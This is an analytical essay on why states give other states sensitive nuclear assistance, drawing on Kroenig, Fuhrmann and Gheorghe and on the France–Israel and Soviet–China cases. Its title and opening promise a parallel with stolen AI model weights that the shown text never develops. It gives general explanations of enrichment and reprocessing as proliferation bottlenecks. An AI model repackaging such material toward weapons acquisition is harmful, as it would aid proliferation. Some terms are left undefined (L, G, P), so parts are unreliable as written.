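# Sensitive Nuclear Assistance, Proliferation Networks and the Onward Spread of Stolen AI Models

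## What is sensitive nuclear assistance?

Sensitive nuclear assistance is help that one state gives another with the parts of a nuclear programme that lead most directly to a bomb. France gave such help to Israel around 1960, the Soviet Union gave it to China in the same years, and China later gave it to Pakistan. All three recipients went on to build nuclear weapons. Political scientists study why governments give this help and how much difference it makes. Similar questions now arise for artificial intelligence, because a thief who copies a trained model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, may keep the copy or pass it on.

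### Fissile material, the main obstacle

A nuclear weapon draws its energy from a chain reaction in which atoms of uranium or plutonium split. Only certain forms of these metals, called fissile, will sustain the reaction. *Fissile Materials Basics* (Union of Concerned Scientists, 2009) calls the lack of weapon-usable material the main constraint on would-be bomb builders. *Importing the Bomb* (Kroenig, 2009) describes how Iraq, for example, tried several methods of making weapons-grade uranium between 1981 and 1991, failed repeatedly, and spent many billions of dollars without getting a weapon.

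Natural uranium is about 99.3 per cent uranium-238, which is useless for a simple bomb, and only about 0.7 per cent fissile uranium-235. Enrichment means raising the share of uranium-235, which is difficult because the two forms behave identically in chemical reactions and differ in mass by only about one per cent. Most power reactors run on fuel with 3 to 5 per cent uranium-235, while weapons-grade uranium has about 90 per cent, and the same plant can make both. According to *Nuclear 101*, a tutorial from the Nuclear Threat Initiative in Washington, only legal prohibitions prevent a country with an enrichment plant from making weapons-grade uranium. Enriching uranium to reactor level takes most of the work needed to reach weapons grade. In May 2025 the US Defense Intelligence Agency judged that Iran, which had enriched uranium well beyond reactor-fuel levels, would have needed "probably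 less than one week" to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026). Turning that uranium into a working weapon would have taken Iran months more, and perhaps a year.

Most uranium enrichment today happens in gas centrifuges, cylinders that spin uranium gas at high speed so that the heavier molecules move towards the wall and the lighter ones, which contain uranium-235, gather near the middle. Each machine enriches the gas only a little, so operators connect many of them in long lines, and each passes a slightly richer stream to the next (*Gas centrifuge*, US Nuclear Regulatory Commission). Older enrichment methods usually needed huge buildings and enormous amounts of electricity, which satellites and intelligence agencies could spot. A centrifuge plant can be small and underground, so a recipient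 of centrifuges can hide them and can quickly switch the plant from reactor fuel to weapons material.

The other route to a bomb uses plutonium, which hardly exists in nature but forms in a nuclear reactor when uranium absorbs neutrons. To extract it, a chemical plant dissolves the used fuel and separates the plutonium, a process called reprocessing. The chemistry is easier than enrichment because plutonium and uranium are different elements, but used fuel is so radioactive that workers must handle it by remote control behind heavy shielding. Some countries reprocess fuel to use the plutonium in civil power reactors. A state with a reactor but no reprocessing plant cannot use its plutonium in a weapon.

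### Where Kroenig draws the line

Kroenig builds his definition around these bottlenecks. A state receives sensitive nuclear assistance when a capable supplier state helps it design and build nuclear weapons, gives it a significant quantity of weapons-grade material, or helps it build an enrichment or reprocessing plant that could produce such material. Supplying key parts of a plant, such as centrifuges, counts even if the recipient constructs the building. He included a case only when at least two sources confirmed it. China's help to Pakistan in the 1980s meets all three criteria. According to Iran Watch, a website that tracks Iran's weapons programmes and their suppliers, China gave Pakistan the complete design of a tested weapon along with weapons-grade uranium, and supported Pakistan's own centrifuge enrichment.

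Kroenig's definition excludes much nuclear trade, including research and power reactors, uranium surveying and mining, fuel services and scientific exchanges. It also excludes the bombers and missiles that might carry a weapon. Kroenig concedes that the line is "often fuzzy in practice", but defends it by arguing that scientists broadly agree that enrichment and reprocessing plants pose a direct danger and that other civil technology is much harder to misuse. The U.S. Code (2014) draws a similar line, defining "sensitive nuclear technology" largely as unpublished information that matters for enrichment or reprocessing plants.

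The definition of sensitive assistance determines which countries count as recipients. Kroenig counts nine countries that acquired nuclear weapons between 1945 and 2000, three of which (Israel, China and Pakistan) had received sensitive assistance. Yet the Belfer Center's notice for *Exporting the Bomb*, a seminar on the same research, states that nearly every nuclear-armed state received substantial outside help. Both claims can be true because they refer to different kinds of help. India, for example, made the plutonium for its first nuclear test, in 1974, in a research reactor that Canada had supplied. A reactor does not count as sensitive assistance, so India is among the six countries that acquired weapons without it.

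The definition also doesn't depend on what the recipient wants. French help with a reprocessing plant puts Japan on Kroenig's list of twelve recipients, though Japan has never built a bomb. North Korea may have helped Syria to build a reactor between 2001 and 2007, but Syria is not on the list because Kroenig found no firm evidence that anything beyond a reactor changed hands. Nor does the definition take account of how much help a state got. A country counts as a recipient for good from the first transfer onwards. Kroenig's table includes Egypt for French reprocessing help from 1980, yet in his narrative he describes Egypt as a country that wanted the bomb and failed for lack of a substantial supplier. A statistical study needs some rule of this sort, but the twelve recipients did not all get the same help as Israel.

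### What a design cannot carry

Sociologists and historians of science use the term tacit knowledge for skills that people gain through practice and cannot fully write down in designs or manuals. For example, anyone can copy a bread recipe, but it takes many loaves to learn to feel when the dough has been kneaded enough.

Nuclear engineering depends heavily on hands-on experience. Inexperienced engineers who have a sound centrifuge design often cannot keep the cylinders from spinning out of control and crashing. Kroenig therefore gives as much weight to people as to drawings in explaining why assistance works. When China supplied Pakistan with enrichment technology in the early 1980s, Chinese technicians stayed until the plant was fully operational. France trained Israeli scientists at its own nuclear sites and let Israeli observers attend French weapon tests. Other scholars draw a more sceptical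 conclusion from the same need for experience, arguing that a recipient without deep experience of its own will struggle even with good designs and equipment.

### Four routes

Technology can leave its first owner in several ways, and they differ in how much of this skill travels with it.

The fullest form of sensitive nuclear assistance is deliberate state transfer, in which a government can send whatever the recipient lacks. France built Israel a large reactor and a reprocessing plant at Dimona, in the Negev desert, and supplied a weapon design and training. The Soviet Union gave China key components for enrichment and reprocessing plants between 1958 and 1960 and trained Chinese technicians to use them. Such a supplier can also answer questions, replace broken parts and keep its engineers on site for years.

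Civil cooperation is legal, public and far more common. One government helps another with research reactors, power stations or the education of nuclear scientists, for electricity or medicine, and usually under inspection. This can still bring a weapon closer. In *The Nuclear Marketplace and Grand Strategy*, Matthew Fuhrmann argues that civil assistance creates a nuclear bureaucracy and a body of trained scientists, and that a state with both becomes more willing to start a weapons programme. India is again an example. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, it used a civilian breeder-reactor programme as cover and obtained a reprocessing plant that served its weapons. Fuhrmann also finds that states receiving civil help are more likely to acquire the bomb. Kroenig's definition deliberately excludes nearly all civil help. When Kroenig tested foreign help with reactors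 separately, its recipients were, by contrast, if anything less likely to get the bomb.

Theft gives the thief a design or material, but no one to teach them how to use it. The Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan copied centrifuge designs while he worked in the Netherlands in the 1970s, and Pakistan's enrichment programme grew from them. Thieves might also steal nuclear material, which would let them skip the hardest step, producing it. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, the world held about 1,250 metric tons of highly enriched uranium and 550 tons of separated plutonium in 2024. Each state is responsible for guarding its own stocks, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations body that inspects nuclear sites, has no legal authority over how states protect them. War adds to the danger. The Congressional Research Service's *Security of Weapons of Mass Destruction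 (WMD)-Related Materials in the Iran Conflict* (March 2026) warned that the Iranian authorities might lose control of such materials because of the fighting, and that smuggling networks could then move them across borders.

In private sales, firms and individuals rather than states supply components, materials or know-how for money, with or without their government's knowledge. Specialists use the term "proliferation network" for a group of people and companies in several countries that does this outside legal controls. The best known is the one that Khan later ran. According to the Congressional Research Service's *China*, official US sources hold that the Chinese government has ended its direct involvement in nuclear and missile transfers, but that companies and individuals based in China continue to export relevant goods, particularly to Iran and North Korea. The distinction between state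 transfers and private sales matters for diplomacy, because protesting to Beijing over a state policy is different from asking it to police its exporters.

Real programmes mix the routes. Pakistan began with stolen designs, then received direct help from China, and later became the source of the technology that reached Iran, Libya and North Korea. How to classify those last transfers is disputed. Kroenig codes them as state assistance. In a talk summarised in the Wilson Center's *Book Discussion*, he argued that Khan was no "rogue scientist" and acted with the acquiescence and support of Pakistan's government. Pakistan is the only supplier he lists for Libya and North Korea, so treating Khan as a private seller would remove both countries from his data and cut the number of recipients from twelve to ten.

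### The treaty and the suppliers' group

Two sets of rules govern this trade. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, usually called the Non-Proliferation Treaty or NPT, came into force in 1970 and has 191 parties, by the count in AP's *Conference at UN to review nuclear nonproliferation treaty fails to reach agreement* (2026); Israel, India and Pakistan never joined. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) and forbids them to help anyone else to a bomb, while all other members promise not to make or acquire nuclear weapons, "not to seek or receive any assistance" in making them, as the Carnegie Endowment (2023) quotes the text, and to accept IAEA inspection. The treaty does not ban enrichment for peaceful purposes, and a member may leave on three months' notice, a step that Iran's parliament put on its agenda in October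 2026, as Zee News reported in *Is Iran getting closer to its first nuke?*

The Nuclear Suppliers Group consists of 48 exporting states that agree on common conditions for selling nuclear goods. It formed in response to India's 1974 nuclear test, which showed that civil imports could be used in a weapons programme. Each member applies the group's guidelines through its own export laws, and the guidelines are not a treaty.

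Neither set of rules covered much of the history above. The Soviet Union helped China, and France helped Israel, before the treaty existed. France and China did not join until 1992, so the treaty did not bind China when it helped Pakistan in the 1980s.

### What the supplier gives up

Whether or not they are legal, these transfers seem to harm the supplier's own interests. *Exporting the Bomb*, a talk at the Cato Institute (Kroenig, 2010), describes what a state stands to lose when a country it is strong enough to invade gets the bomb. It can no longer intervene there without risking nuclear retaliation, and its threats to intervene lose their force. It may be drawn into regional crises. It must also spend diplomatic and intelligence effort on monitoring the new arsenal, and its promises of protection matter less to allies that have nuclear weapons of their own.

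The supplier may also be arming a future enemy. Soviet help to China ended in 1960, China tested its first bomb in 1964, and by 1969 Soviet and Chinese troops were fighting on their common border. The supplier also cannot be sure that the recipient will keep the technology to itself. China helped Pakistan, which later became a supplier. Governments have nonetheless given this help repeatedly, surrendering part of their own military advantage. Kroenig finds that they often provided sensitive materials and technology at little or no cost to the recipient, so profit alone does not seem to explain why they took these risks.

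## Why would a state help another state build the bomb?

Matthew Kroenig, a political scientist at Georgetown University, argues that a new nuclear arsenal harms some countries more than others. A supplier that could send an army to the recipient stands to lose its freedom to intervene there and some of its value as a protector. A supplier without that ability has much less to lose, and it may gain if the new bomb constrains a stronger rival. Kroenig tested this argument in *Exporting the Bomb*, a 2009 article in the *American Political Science Review*, and published a book with the same title in 2010.

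### Who loses when another state gets the bomb

Power projection is a state's ability to deploy military force on another state's territory. Kroenig treats it as relative, so a state can be strong towards one recipient and weak towards another. In his Cato talk, the test was whether a state could invade the would-be nuclear power with ground troops. If that power is Iran, the United States passes because it can send forces almost anywhere, and some states in the region may pass too. All other countries count as weak in relation to Iran, however rich they are.

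The disadvantages already described, such as less freedom to intervene and weaker threats, apply to a state that could have invaded the new nuclear power. A weak state could never invade, and its threats already carried no weight, so it loses nothing in either respect when the other state gets the bomb. It also cannot be drawn into a war that its army cannot reach, and it has no alliances to lose with the new nuclear power's neighbours because it does not protect them.

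*The Nuclear Revolution, Relative Gains, and International Nuclear Assistance* proposes that states give nuclear help to constrain countries more powerful than themselves. A weak state that has a quarrel with a stronger one benefits when the stronger one loses.

According to George Michael of the US Air Force Counterproliferation Center, who reviewed the book for *Strategic Studies Quarterly*, Kroenig argues that strong states have reason to oppose the bomb even in friendly hands. Allies that can defend themselves no longer need a strong state's troops, but the ability to use force abroad brings influence, and governments do not willingly give that up to save the expense of protecting others. Kroenig applies the same reasoning to an old dispute over whether the spread of nuclear weapons is dangerous. Some scholars think nuclear weapons prevent wars by frightening both sides, while others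 think each new arsenal makes nuclear war more likely. Kroenig thinks the answer depends on whose interests are at stake, because the same arsenal can harm a state that projects power and benefit one that does not.

The least convincing part of this reasoning is the idea that a weak state is safe. The five costs that Kroenig listed at Cato all concern influence and freedom of action. They leave out the risk that the recipient, or someone who gets the technology from the recipient, uses a bomb against the supplier. That risk does not depend on whether the supplier can send its army abroad. Michael makes the related point that terrorists could strike a weak country as easily as a strong one. A government that took this danger seriously would hesitate to help anybody, whatever its military reach.

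### From costs to predictions

Kroenig predicts that a state is more likely to help another build the bomb the more it gains from having that bomb tie down a shared enemy. It is less likely to help the more freedom of action it would itself lose, and the more harshly its own protector would punish it.

How much a state stands to lose by helping another build the bomb depends on its ability to project military power over the recipient. The stronger it is relative to the recipient, the more options it would lose, and the less likely it is to help. How much it stands to gain depends on whether they share an enemy. France and Israel both saw Gamal Abdel Nasser's Egypt as an adversary, in France's case partly because Egypt was supporting the rebels fighting French rule in Algeria. China and Pakistan were both rivals of India. In each pair, the supplier could expect the recipient's bomb to cause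 trouble for their shared adversary.

A superpower can project force everywhere, so a new nuclear arsenal anywhere is a disadvantage to it. It therefore refuses to help other states build the bomb and presses other governments to refuse too. This pressure works best on countries that rely on the superpower for their security, because they must weigh the benefit of helping a third country against the danger of angering their protector. In 1985 Argentina, which belonged to a US-led defence treaty, planned to provide Libya with reprocessing facilities but backed out under American pressure, according to Michael.

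French help to Israel is harder to fit to the prediction. Michael explains that a nuclear-armed France could ignore Washington. But France did not test a bomb until February 1960, after the help had begun, and it was a member of NATO throughout. Whether France counts as dependent on a superpower is partly a matter of judgement, and that judgement decides whether the case supports the prediction. American pressure also varied. After learning of the Dimona reactor, Washington settled for short, closely managed visits. In the 1980s it wanted Pakistan's help against the Soviet army in Afghanistan more than it wanted to stop Pakistan's bomb. A superpower that opposes proliferation in principle may still impose a small P when it needs something else.

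Scholars usually say that a promise of protection removes a country's reason to want nuclear weapons. If Kroenig is right about protectors, the promise also discourages that country from supplying such weapons to others. An excerpt from his article in Good Authority's *Why Do States Share Nuclear Secrets?* (2008) applies this to the collapse of the Soviet Union, which left several states, including North Korea, without a protector. North Korea could then export nuclear technology without antagonising a powerful friend.

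### The statistical test

Kroenig compiled a data set covering 1951 to 2000. Each observation pairs a possible supplier with a possible recipient in a given year, for example France and Israel in 1960, and records whether sensitive assistance took place. The possible suppliers are all states that had nuclear weapons or had mastered parts of the fuel cycle, such as enrichment or reprocessing. The possible recipients are all states without nuclear weapons.

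In nearly every observation, no sensitive nuclear assistance took place. To illustrate the proportions with round figures, ten suppliers, a hundred possible recipients and fifty years would give 50,000 observations. Kroenig's companion study lists only twelve recipients. If each got help for five years, assistance would occur in about 60 observations, or roughly one in 800. Standard regression tends to underestimate the probability of events this rare, so Kroenig used methods that correct for it. He also used matching, which compares cases that are similar in most respects but differ in the factor under study.

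Kroenig found support for all three predictions. Suppliers were less likely to help countries over which they could project power and more likely to help countries with which they shared an enemy. States vulnerable to superpower pressure were less likely to help any country. He concludes that the supplier's strategic position matters more than any other factor he examined.

IGERT's *Understanding Why Nuclear States Provide Sensitive Nuclear Assistance*, a summary from the training programme that supported his doctoral work, reports that economic conditions and trade dependence have only a small influence on whether states provide such assistance.

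Good Authority reports that states that had signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty were also less likely to be suppliers. The treaty itself may have caused little of this difference, because governments choose whether to join, and those with no wish to export bomb technology give up nothing by promising not to. France and China, two of the main suppliers, stayed out until 1992, and Pakistan never joined.

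### Money

The usual explanation for nuclear exports used to be commercial. A *New York Times* article of December 2008, to which Good Authority was responding, speculated that France had helped Israel because of "substantial commercial ties". Analysts have explained North Korea's exports similarly, since it has few other ways to earn foreign currency. If money were the main reason, suppliers would tend to be poor countries, or countries whose nuclear industries needed export orders, and they would charge high prices and sell to anyone who could pay. Under Kroenig's theory, there is no reason to expect any of this, but it should matter a great deal whose enemy the customer is.

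Much of the evidence goes against the view that states help for money. Suppliers often charged little or nothing, and in Kroenig's data their economic circumstances are a poor predictor of whether they helped. Michael, who admires Kroenig's book, thinks it gives money too little weight. North Korea's apparent help to Syria and Russia's to Iran look largely commercial to him. He also argues that money held A. Q. Khan's network together, whatever Pakistan's leaders hoped to gain from it.

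Payment can also take forms that trade statistics miss. According to Michael, Khan gave China knowledge of advanced centrifuges, which he had stolen in Europe, in return for a weapon design and weapons-grade uranium. Neither government would have recorded that exchange as an export. National figures also miss what individual officials and middlemen earned. Kroenig's test is therefore stronger evidence against the idea that poor or trade-dependent states sell the bomb than against the idea that somebody profits.

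The two explanations are more compatible than their supporters sometimes suggest. According to IGERT, Kroenig accepts that states have sometimes helped for economic gain, but not when doing so would undermine their own security. Security then determines which customers are acceptable, and money can still influence which of them get help. The title of Kroenig's doctoral thesis, *The Enemy of My Enemy Is My Customer*, combines the two motives. The overlap between them makes the statistical result harder to interpret, because a government that sold only to its enemies' enemies, purely for cash, would produce the same pattern in the data as one that gave the technology away to hurt a rival. Price is the best way to tell these motives apart, so the security explanation depends heavily on the evidence that much of the help was nearly free.

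### Civil trade as foreign policy

Matthew Fuhrmann studied the much larger trade in civil nuclear technology, which Kroenig's definition mostly leaves out. In *The Nuclear Marketplace and Grand Strategy* he argues that governments use reactors, fuel and training, like other tools of foreign policy, to reward friends and balance against threats. In his statistical tests, suppliers were more likely to sign civil nuclear cooperation agreements with military allies and countries that shared an enemy with them, and less likely to sign them with countries they had recently fought.

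Kroenig and Fuhrmann agree about shared enemies but disagree about allies. Fuhrmann expects a strong state to help a weaker ally in order to maintain the alliance, whereas Kroenig expects strong states to withhold help even from allies. Fuhrmann's model correctly predicted American civil nuclear cooperation with Iran between 1957 and 1979, when Iran was an American ally. He also cites the 2005 agreement in which the United States offered civil nuclear trade to India, partly to counter the rise of China. A defender of Kroenig could answer that India already had the bomb, so the deal did not further limit Washington's freedom of action. Iran is a better test because it had no bomb. But a research reactor and its fuel fall below Kroenig's threshold for sensitive assistance, so the two theories may describe different parts of the same trade, in which strong states use civil technology to gain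 influence and keep the sensitive plants to themselves.

Fuhrmann also finds that states pursuing nuclear weapons were more likely to receive civil nuclear technology, and that states that had legally renounced them were less likely to receive it. This is consistent with Kroenig's result on the treaty, because Kroenig looked at whether the supplier had signed and Fuhrmann at what the recipient had promised. Together the results suggest that signatories were less inclined to export the most dangerous technology, and that renouncing nuclear weapons did little to help a state obtain civil technology.

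Fuhrmann examined ten agreements that his model failed to predict, including West Germany's with Brazil and Italy's with Iraq, both signed in 1975. Brazil and Iraq are also on Kroenig's list of twelve recipients, and their suppliers were NATO members that relied on American protection. Washington objected to the German deal, but West Germany went ahead. These cases are awkward for both theories and look like the work of export industries seeking orders. The ten cases also led Fuhrmann to test whether suppliers favour countries with oil and whether new exporters behave differently from established ones. He found no significant support for either explanation. A few important deals therefore lack a good general explanation, which is perhaps unsurprising when one contract could be worth billions.

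### A buyers' market

In *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (2019), Eliza Gheorghe of Bilkent University argues that nuclear technology spreads when many suppliers compete to sell it, because buyers can then play them off against one another. Even a buyer negotiating with a single seller has this leverage, since both sides know that it could turn to others. Sellers respond with lower prices, looser rules about use, and larger reactors, which produce more plutonium. A supplier that insists on strict inspection may lose the contract to one that does not.

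The sellers in her account care more about market share than profit, which weakens one of Kroenig's best arguments. A firm that wants to enter a market may sell its first plant at a loss, so a low price does not prove a strategic motive. This objection works well for reactors and reprocessing plants, but it is much less convincing for China's gift of a bomb design to Pakistan, since there was no market in bomb designs for China to win.

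In Gheorghe's theory, the great powers try to restrain this competition by forming a cartel whose members agree not to sell enrichment or reprocessing plants and to demand inspections with any other nuclear exports. Their success depends on how many great powers there are and how bitterly they compete. One dominant power can impose rules on its own. Two powers on reasonable terms can cooperate, as the United States and the Soviet Union did from 1975 in creating the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Cooperation is much harder for two bitter rivals, and hardest when there are several. Kroenig's theory explains which pairs of countries will deal with each other, while Gheorghe's explains why the whole trade grows in some decades and shrinks in others.

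To test this, she traced the suppliers of 774 research reactors, 671 power reactors and 254 enrichment or reprocessing plants, using documents from twenty archives and sources in eight languages. Seven states acquired nuclear weapons between 1945 and 1974, when the superpowers were bitter rivals, and two did so between 1975 and 1990. From 1991 to 2014, when the United States was dominant, North Korea joined the list and South Africa left it.

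The totals fit her theory, but they overstate the slowdown in proliferation. The early seven include the United States and Britain, which are not among the eight countries whose programmes, by her own account, got some help from the nuclear market. Without them, the slowdown is modest, from five states in thirty years, or one every six years, to one every eight years between 1975 and 1990. Her figures for the trade itself are better evidence for the theory, since sales of enrichment and reprocessing plants fell sharply once the cartel existed.

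Kroenig and Gheorghe disagree most clearly about the period after the Cold War. Kroenig worries that the Soviet collapse left potential suppliers without a protector to restrain them, while Gheorghe expects supply to be controlled best when a single power dominates. Pakistan's transfers to Iran, Libya and North Korea, which Kroenig dates from 1987 to 2002, seem to support Kroenig. But Gheorghe counts sales of whole facilities rather than parts, and treats smuggling rings as a separate and less important route to the bomb, so much of what Pakistan's network supplied falls outside her figures. As legal sales of complete plants declined, illegal sales of components became a larger share of the problem.

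Kroenig's and Gheorghe's explanations lead to different expectations about China. Kroenig argues, in a passage quoted by Good Authority, that as China's armed forces gain reach, it has more to lose from distant nuclear arsenals and should grow more careful about exports. Gheorghe expects suppliers to become harder to control as several great powers compete again. Woodslane, a bookseller, gives the same warning in its description of her book, *Market of Doom*. Both could be right if China exports less but also does less to help Washington restrain other suppliers.

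### Officials and scientists

Kroenig and Gheorghe both treat each supplier as a single decision-maker. Gheorghe does so because firms need government approval to export nuclear technology. But that approval does not show who wanted the deal. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, has argued that a country's nuclear establishment may press for a bomb for reasons of its own. His argument can also apply to suppliers. Atomic agencies want partners, budgets and orders for their engineers, and scientists may feel more loyalty to foreign colleagues than to their own diplomats.

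If such people drive the trade, we would expect some help to go further than ministers intended and to continue after they changed their minds. Kroenig's theory gives no reason to expect either, but there are hints of both in the record. President de Gaulle moved to end official cooperation with Israel in 1960, but French companies continued to work on their contracts, and Kroenig dates the end of French assistance to 1965. The question of whether Khan acted for himself or for Pakistan raises the same issue more sharply.

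Sagan nonetheless sided with Kroenig on the main point. His endorsement of the book praises it for showing that governments do not sell such technology "in a fit of strategic absentmindedness". This fairly describes the cases in which heads of government clearly made the decision. Kroenig's data are less able to rule out the influence of officials, because they cover states' strategic positions but not how much freedom their atomic agencies had. The explanation based on officials' influence has been tested less systematically than the others, which may be part of why it is relatively weak in this debate.

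### Twelve recipients and a narrow definition

Kroenig's thousands of observations without nuclear assistance cannot make up for how few cases of assistance there are. France supplied five of his twelve recipients (Israel, Japan, Pakistan, Taiwan and Egypt), and Pakistan supplied three more (Iran, Libya and North Korea). Decisions by the same government are not independent of one another, so the twelve cases represent fewer than twelve separate choices. If Khan was a private seller, Pakistan's three transfers were not state decisions, and they are among the cases that best fit the idea that weak states provide assistance to make trouble for strong ones.

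Kroenig admits that sweeping generalisations are unwise because proliferation is rare. Beyond the statistical corrections, his main defence is that individual case histories show governments reasoning as he says they do. Refusals also support his argument, because they give him something to compare the transfers with. In his companion study, Egypt asked first the Soviet Union and then China for sensitive assistance, beginning in the 1960s, and both refused. Even so, the general direction of his results deserves more confidence than any precise estimate of their size.

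A second complaint is that Kroenig's definition excludes cases that would count against his argument. It leaves out American nuclear cooperation with Britain and France, on the grounds that both already had the bomb and that the help concerned delivery systems. It also leaves out Canada's reactor for India, Russia's for Iran, and North Korea's work in Syria, which some analysts regard as the clearest example of a sale for money. The United States and the Soviet Union exported many reactors, so if reactors counted, the strongest states would look much less like abstainers.

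Kroenig's technical case for separating sensitive nuclear assistance from civil nuclear trade still stands. Fuhrmann's results give Kroenig some independent support, since shared enemies predict civil trade as well, but they do not support the idea that strong states keep nuclear technology to themselves. The prediction about power projection therefore holds for enrichment, reprocessing and weapon design, but it would be a mistake to extend it to nuclear exports in general.

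### Why did the Soviet Union help China?

Two of Kroenig's three predictions imply that the sensitive help the Soviet Union gave China from 1958 to 1960, already described, should have been among the least likely transfers. The Soviet Union shared a long border with China and could have invaded it. It was also a superpower, and Kroenig expects superpowers to oppose the spread of nuclear weapons everywhere.

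Kroenig attributes Soviet nuclear help to China to their shared enemy, the United States. He writes that Moscow feared an American attack on China after the 1958 Taiwan Strait crisis and wanted China to be able to deter one. Michael adds that Soviet leaders saw the United States as their main adversary and accepted the drawbacks of a stronger China. The help was short-lived. Nikita Khrushchev decided that a nuclear-armed China would harm Soviet interests in Asia, and by the late 1960s his successors were considering an attack on the Chinese arsenal. One would expect this reversal if the Soviet Union had at first misjudged how much a nuclear-armed China would harm it.

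The timing doesn't fit part of this account. Moscow signed an agreement to help China's weapons programme in October 1957, ten months before the Taiwan crisis began, so the crisis cannot explain the original decision, though it may explain why the Soviet Union went on to deliver the equipment. Some historians instead stress that Khrushchev needed Mao Zedong's political support within the communist movement. He would then have provided the technology in exchange for loyalty, which is closer to Fuhrmann's view of nuclear trade than to Kroenig's.

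Kroenig's conditions can point in opposite directions, and his theory doesn't predict which will prevail. If a strong state refuses to help, we can conclude afterwards that L was larger than G, and if it helps, that G was larger than L. A statistical model can estimate how the two usually balance, but only if the data include enough cases in which they conflict. Among Kroenig's twelve recipients, they conflict most sharply in China's case. Soviet help to China can reasonably be treated as an exception to a probabilistic rule, but it had large consequences, since China went on to supply Pakistan, and Pakistan supplied others.

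## What happened when states passed on nuclear technology?

Soviet help to China is one of the twelve cases behind Kroenig's statistics. For each recipient, Kroenig recorded when the help began, who gave it and what kind it was. The last column below, drawn from the same data, shows which recipients later became suppliers.

| Recipient | First help | Supplier | Kind of help | Later supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
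| China | 1958 | Soviet Union | Reprocessing, enrichment | Pakistan, Iran, Algeria |
| Israel | 1959 | France | Reprocessing, weapon design | None |
| Japan | 1971 | France | Reprocessing | None |
| Pakistan | 1974 | France, China | Reprocessing, enrichment, weapon design | Iran, Libya, North Korea |
| Taiwan | 1975 | France | Reprocessing | None |
| Iraq | 1976 | Italy | Reprocessing | None |
| Brazil | 1979 | Germany | Reprocessing, enrichment | None |
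| Egypt | 1980 | France | Reprocessing | None |
| Iran | 1984 | China, Pakistan | Reprocessing, enrichment | None |
| Algeria | 1986 | China | Reprocessing | None |
| Libya | 1997 | Pakistan | Reprocessing, enrichment, weapon design | None |
| North Korea | 1997 | Pakistan | Reprocessing, enrichment | None |

The table lists six suppliers and fourteen supplier–recipient pairs. Kroenig adds that many people suspect Pakistan also gave Iran and North Korea a weapon design, but that nobody has firm proof. Some entries look doubtful. The table lists reprocessing among the things Pakistan gave North Korea, but Pakistan mainly exported centrifuge technology, and North Korea had already separated plutonium by itself before 1997. The table is more reliable on who helped whom than on exactly what they provided.

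### France and Israel

In 1955 Israel's prime minister, David Ben-Gurion, asked Shimon Peres, the official who ran the defence ministry, to find out how Israel could make nuclear explosives. According to *The U.S. Discovery of Israel's Secret Nuclear Project* (Cohen and Burr, 2015), the head of Israel's atomic energy commission wanted to rely on Israeli science, but Peres preferred to buy the most complete package he could from abroad. The United States was willing to discuss a reactor that could produce plutonium, but only with strict inspection, and Israel dropped the idea.

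France became the supplier because of the Suez crisis. Egypt nationalised the Suez Canal in July 1956, and in September the French and Israeli atomic commissions agreed in principle that France would supply Israel with a small research reactor. French leaders approved the deal in October at Sèvres, near Paris, during the secret conference at which France, Britain and Israel planned their attack on Egypt. The Soviet Union answered the attack with nuclear threats. France became more determined to have its own bomb and agreed to help Israel get one too. Over the next year of negotiations, the plan changed from a small reactor to a large one suited to making plutonium. Peres signed the agreement in October 1957, two years before the date in Kroenig's table.

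Other suppliers were involved too. According to the Jewish Virtual Library, Israel bought the reprocessing plant under a separate contract with a French company, Saint-Gobain. Norway sold Israel 20 tons of heavy water, which this type of reactor needs to run on natural uranium. The water came from surplus British stocks, and Israel promised to use it peacefully. Norway and Britain do not appear in Kroenig's table because heavy water falls outside his definition of sensitive nuclear assistance.

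In *Interview with André Finkelstein by Avner Cohen* (Cohen 1993), Finkelstein, an official in the French atomic commission's international department, recalled France's motives for cooperating with Israel. He cited sympathy for Israel, hostility to Arab governments during the Algerian War, and a general drive to export. He also recalled an argument, which he thought was stupid, from a general on the commission's board: half of America's physicists were Jewish and must be passing their secrets to Israel, so France would get those secrets by cooperating.

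Finkelstein also remembered the reactor as very expensive. Guy Mollet, the prime minister who approved the sale, wanted to make money from it, and Israel had to buy two dilapidated French ships as part of the payment. This counts against Kroenig's case for a strategic motive, which relies partly on suppliers having charged little or nothing. Finkelstein had never seen the contract and could not give a figure, so his memory is not conclusive. But it suggests that a shared enemy made Israel an acceptable customer and that France then charged as much as it could.

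Israel's reactor project stayed secret from Washington for almost three years. American diplomats first heard of the reactor in the summer of 1960, from an American company employee. When the US ambassador flew near the site that September, his Israeli host told him it was a textile plant. Cohen and Burr think that if the United States had found out a year or two earlier, its pressure on France and Norway might have ended the project. They may be right, though Washington did little once it knew.

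By then the French government was already pulling out. According to Aronson (2011), in *From the “Lavon Affair” to the Six Day War*, de Gaulle secretly warned Israel around May 1960 that he would cancel the 1957 agreement. Finkelstein explained that de Gaulle wanted peace in Algeria and needed to appease Arab governments. Finkelstein told Cohen that, according to the head of the French company building the reactor, Paris ordered the company to dismiss its staff, and on the same day the Israelis set up another company and hired the same people to finish the job. Saint-Gobain also carried on with the reprocessing plant. Finkelstein thought that de Gaulle probably knew.

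The evidence that France helped with the weapon itself is uneven. The Los Angeles Times' *France Reportedly Gave Nuclear Data to Israel* (1986) carried a Reuters report of a newspaper interview with Francis Perrin, who led the French atomic commission's scientific work from 1951 to 1970. Perrin said France had given Israel bomb technology: "We considered we could give Israel the secrets provided they kept it to themselves." Kroenig's statement that Israeli observers attended French nuclear tests is less certain; Finkelstein did not believe it, although he admitted he was not sure. Perrin's remark shows that French officials had considered whether Israel might pass the secrets on, and Kroenig's table does not list Israel as a supplier.

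### The Soviet Union and China

Newly opened Chinese archives have changed the account of Soviet nuclear help to China. *Between Aid and Restriction* (Shen and Xia, 2012) traces that help to the power struggle among Stalin's successors. In 1954, Nikita Khrushchev wanted Mao Zedong's backing against his rivals in Moscow, so he agreed to help China with peaceful nuclear research. Soviet engineers built a research reactor, helped look for uranium and trained Chinese scientists. Mao intended from the beginning to use this help to build a weapon, but Soviet officials avoided the subject of weapons whenever the Chinese raised it.

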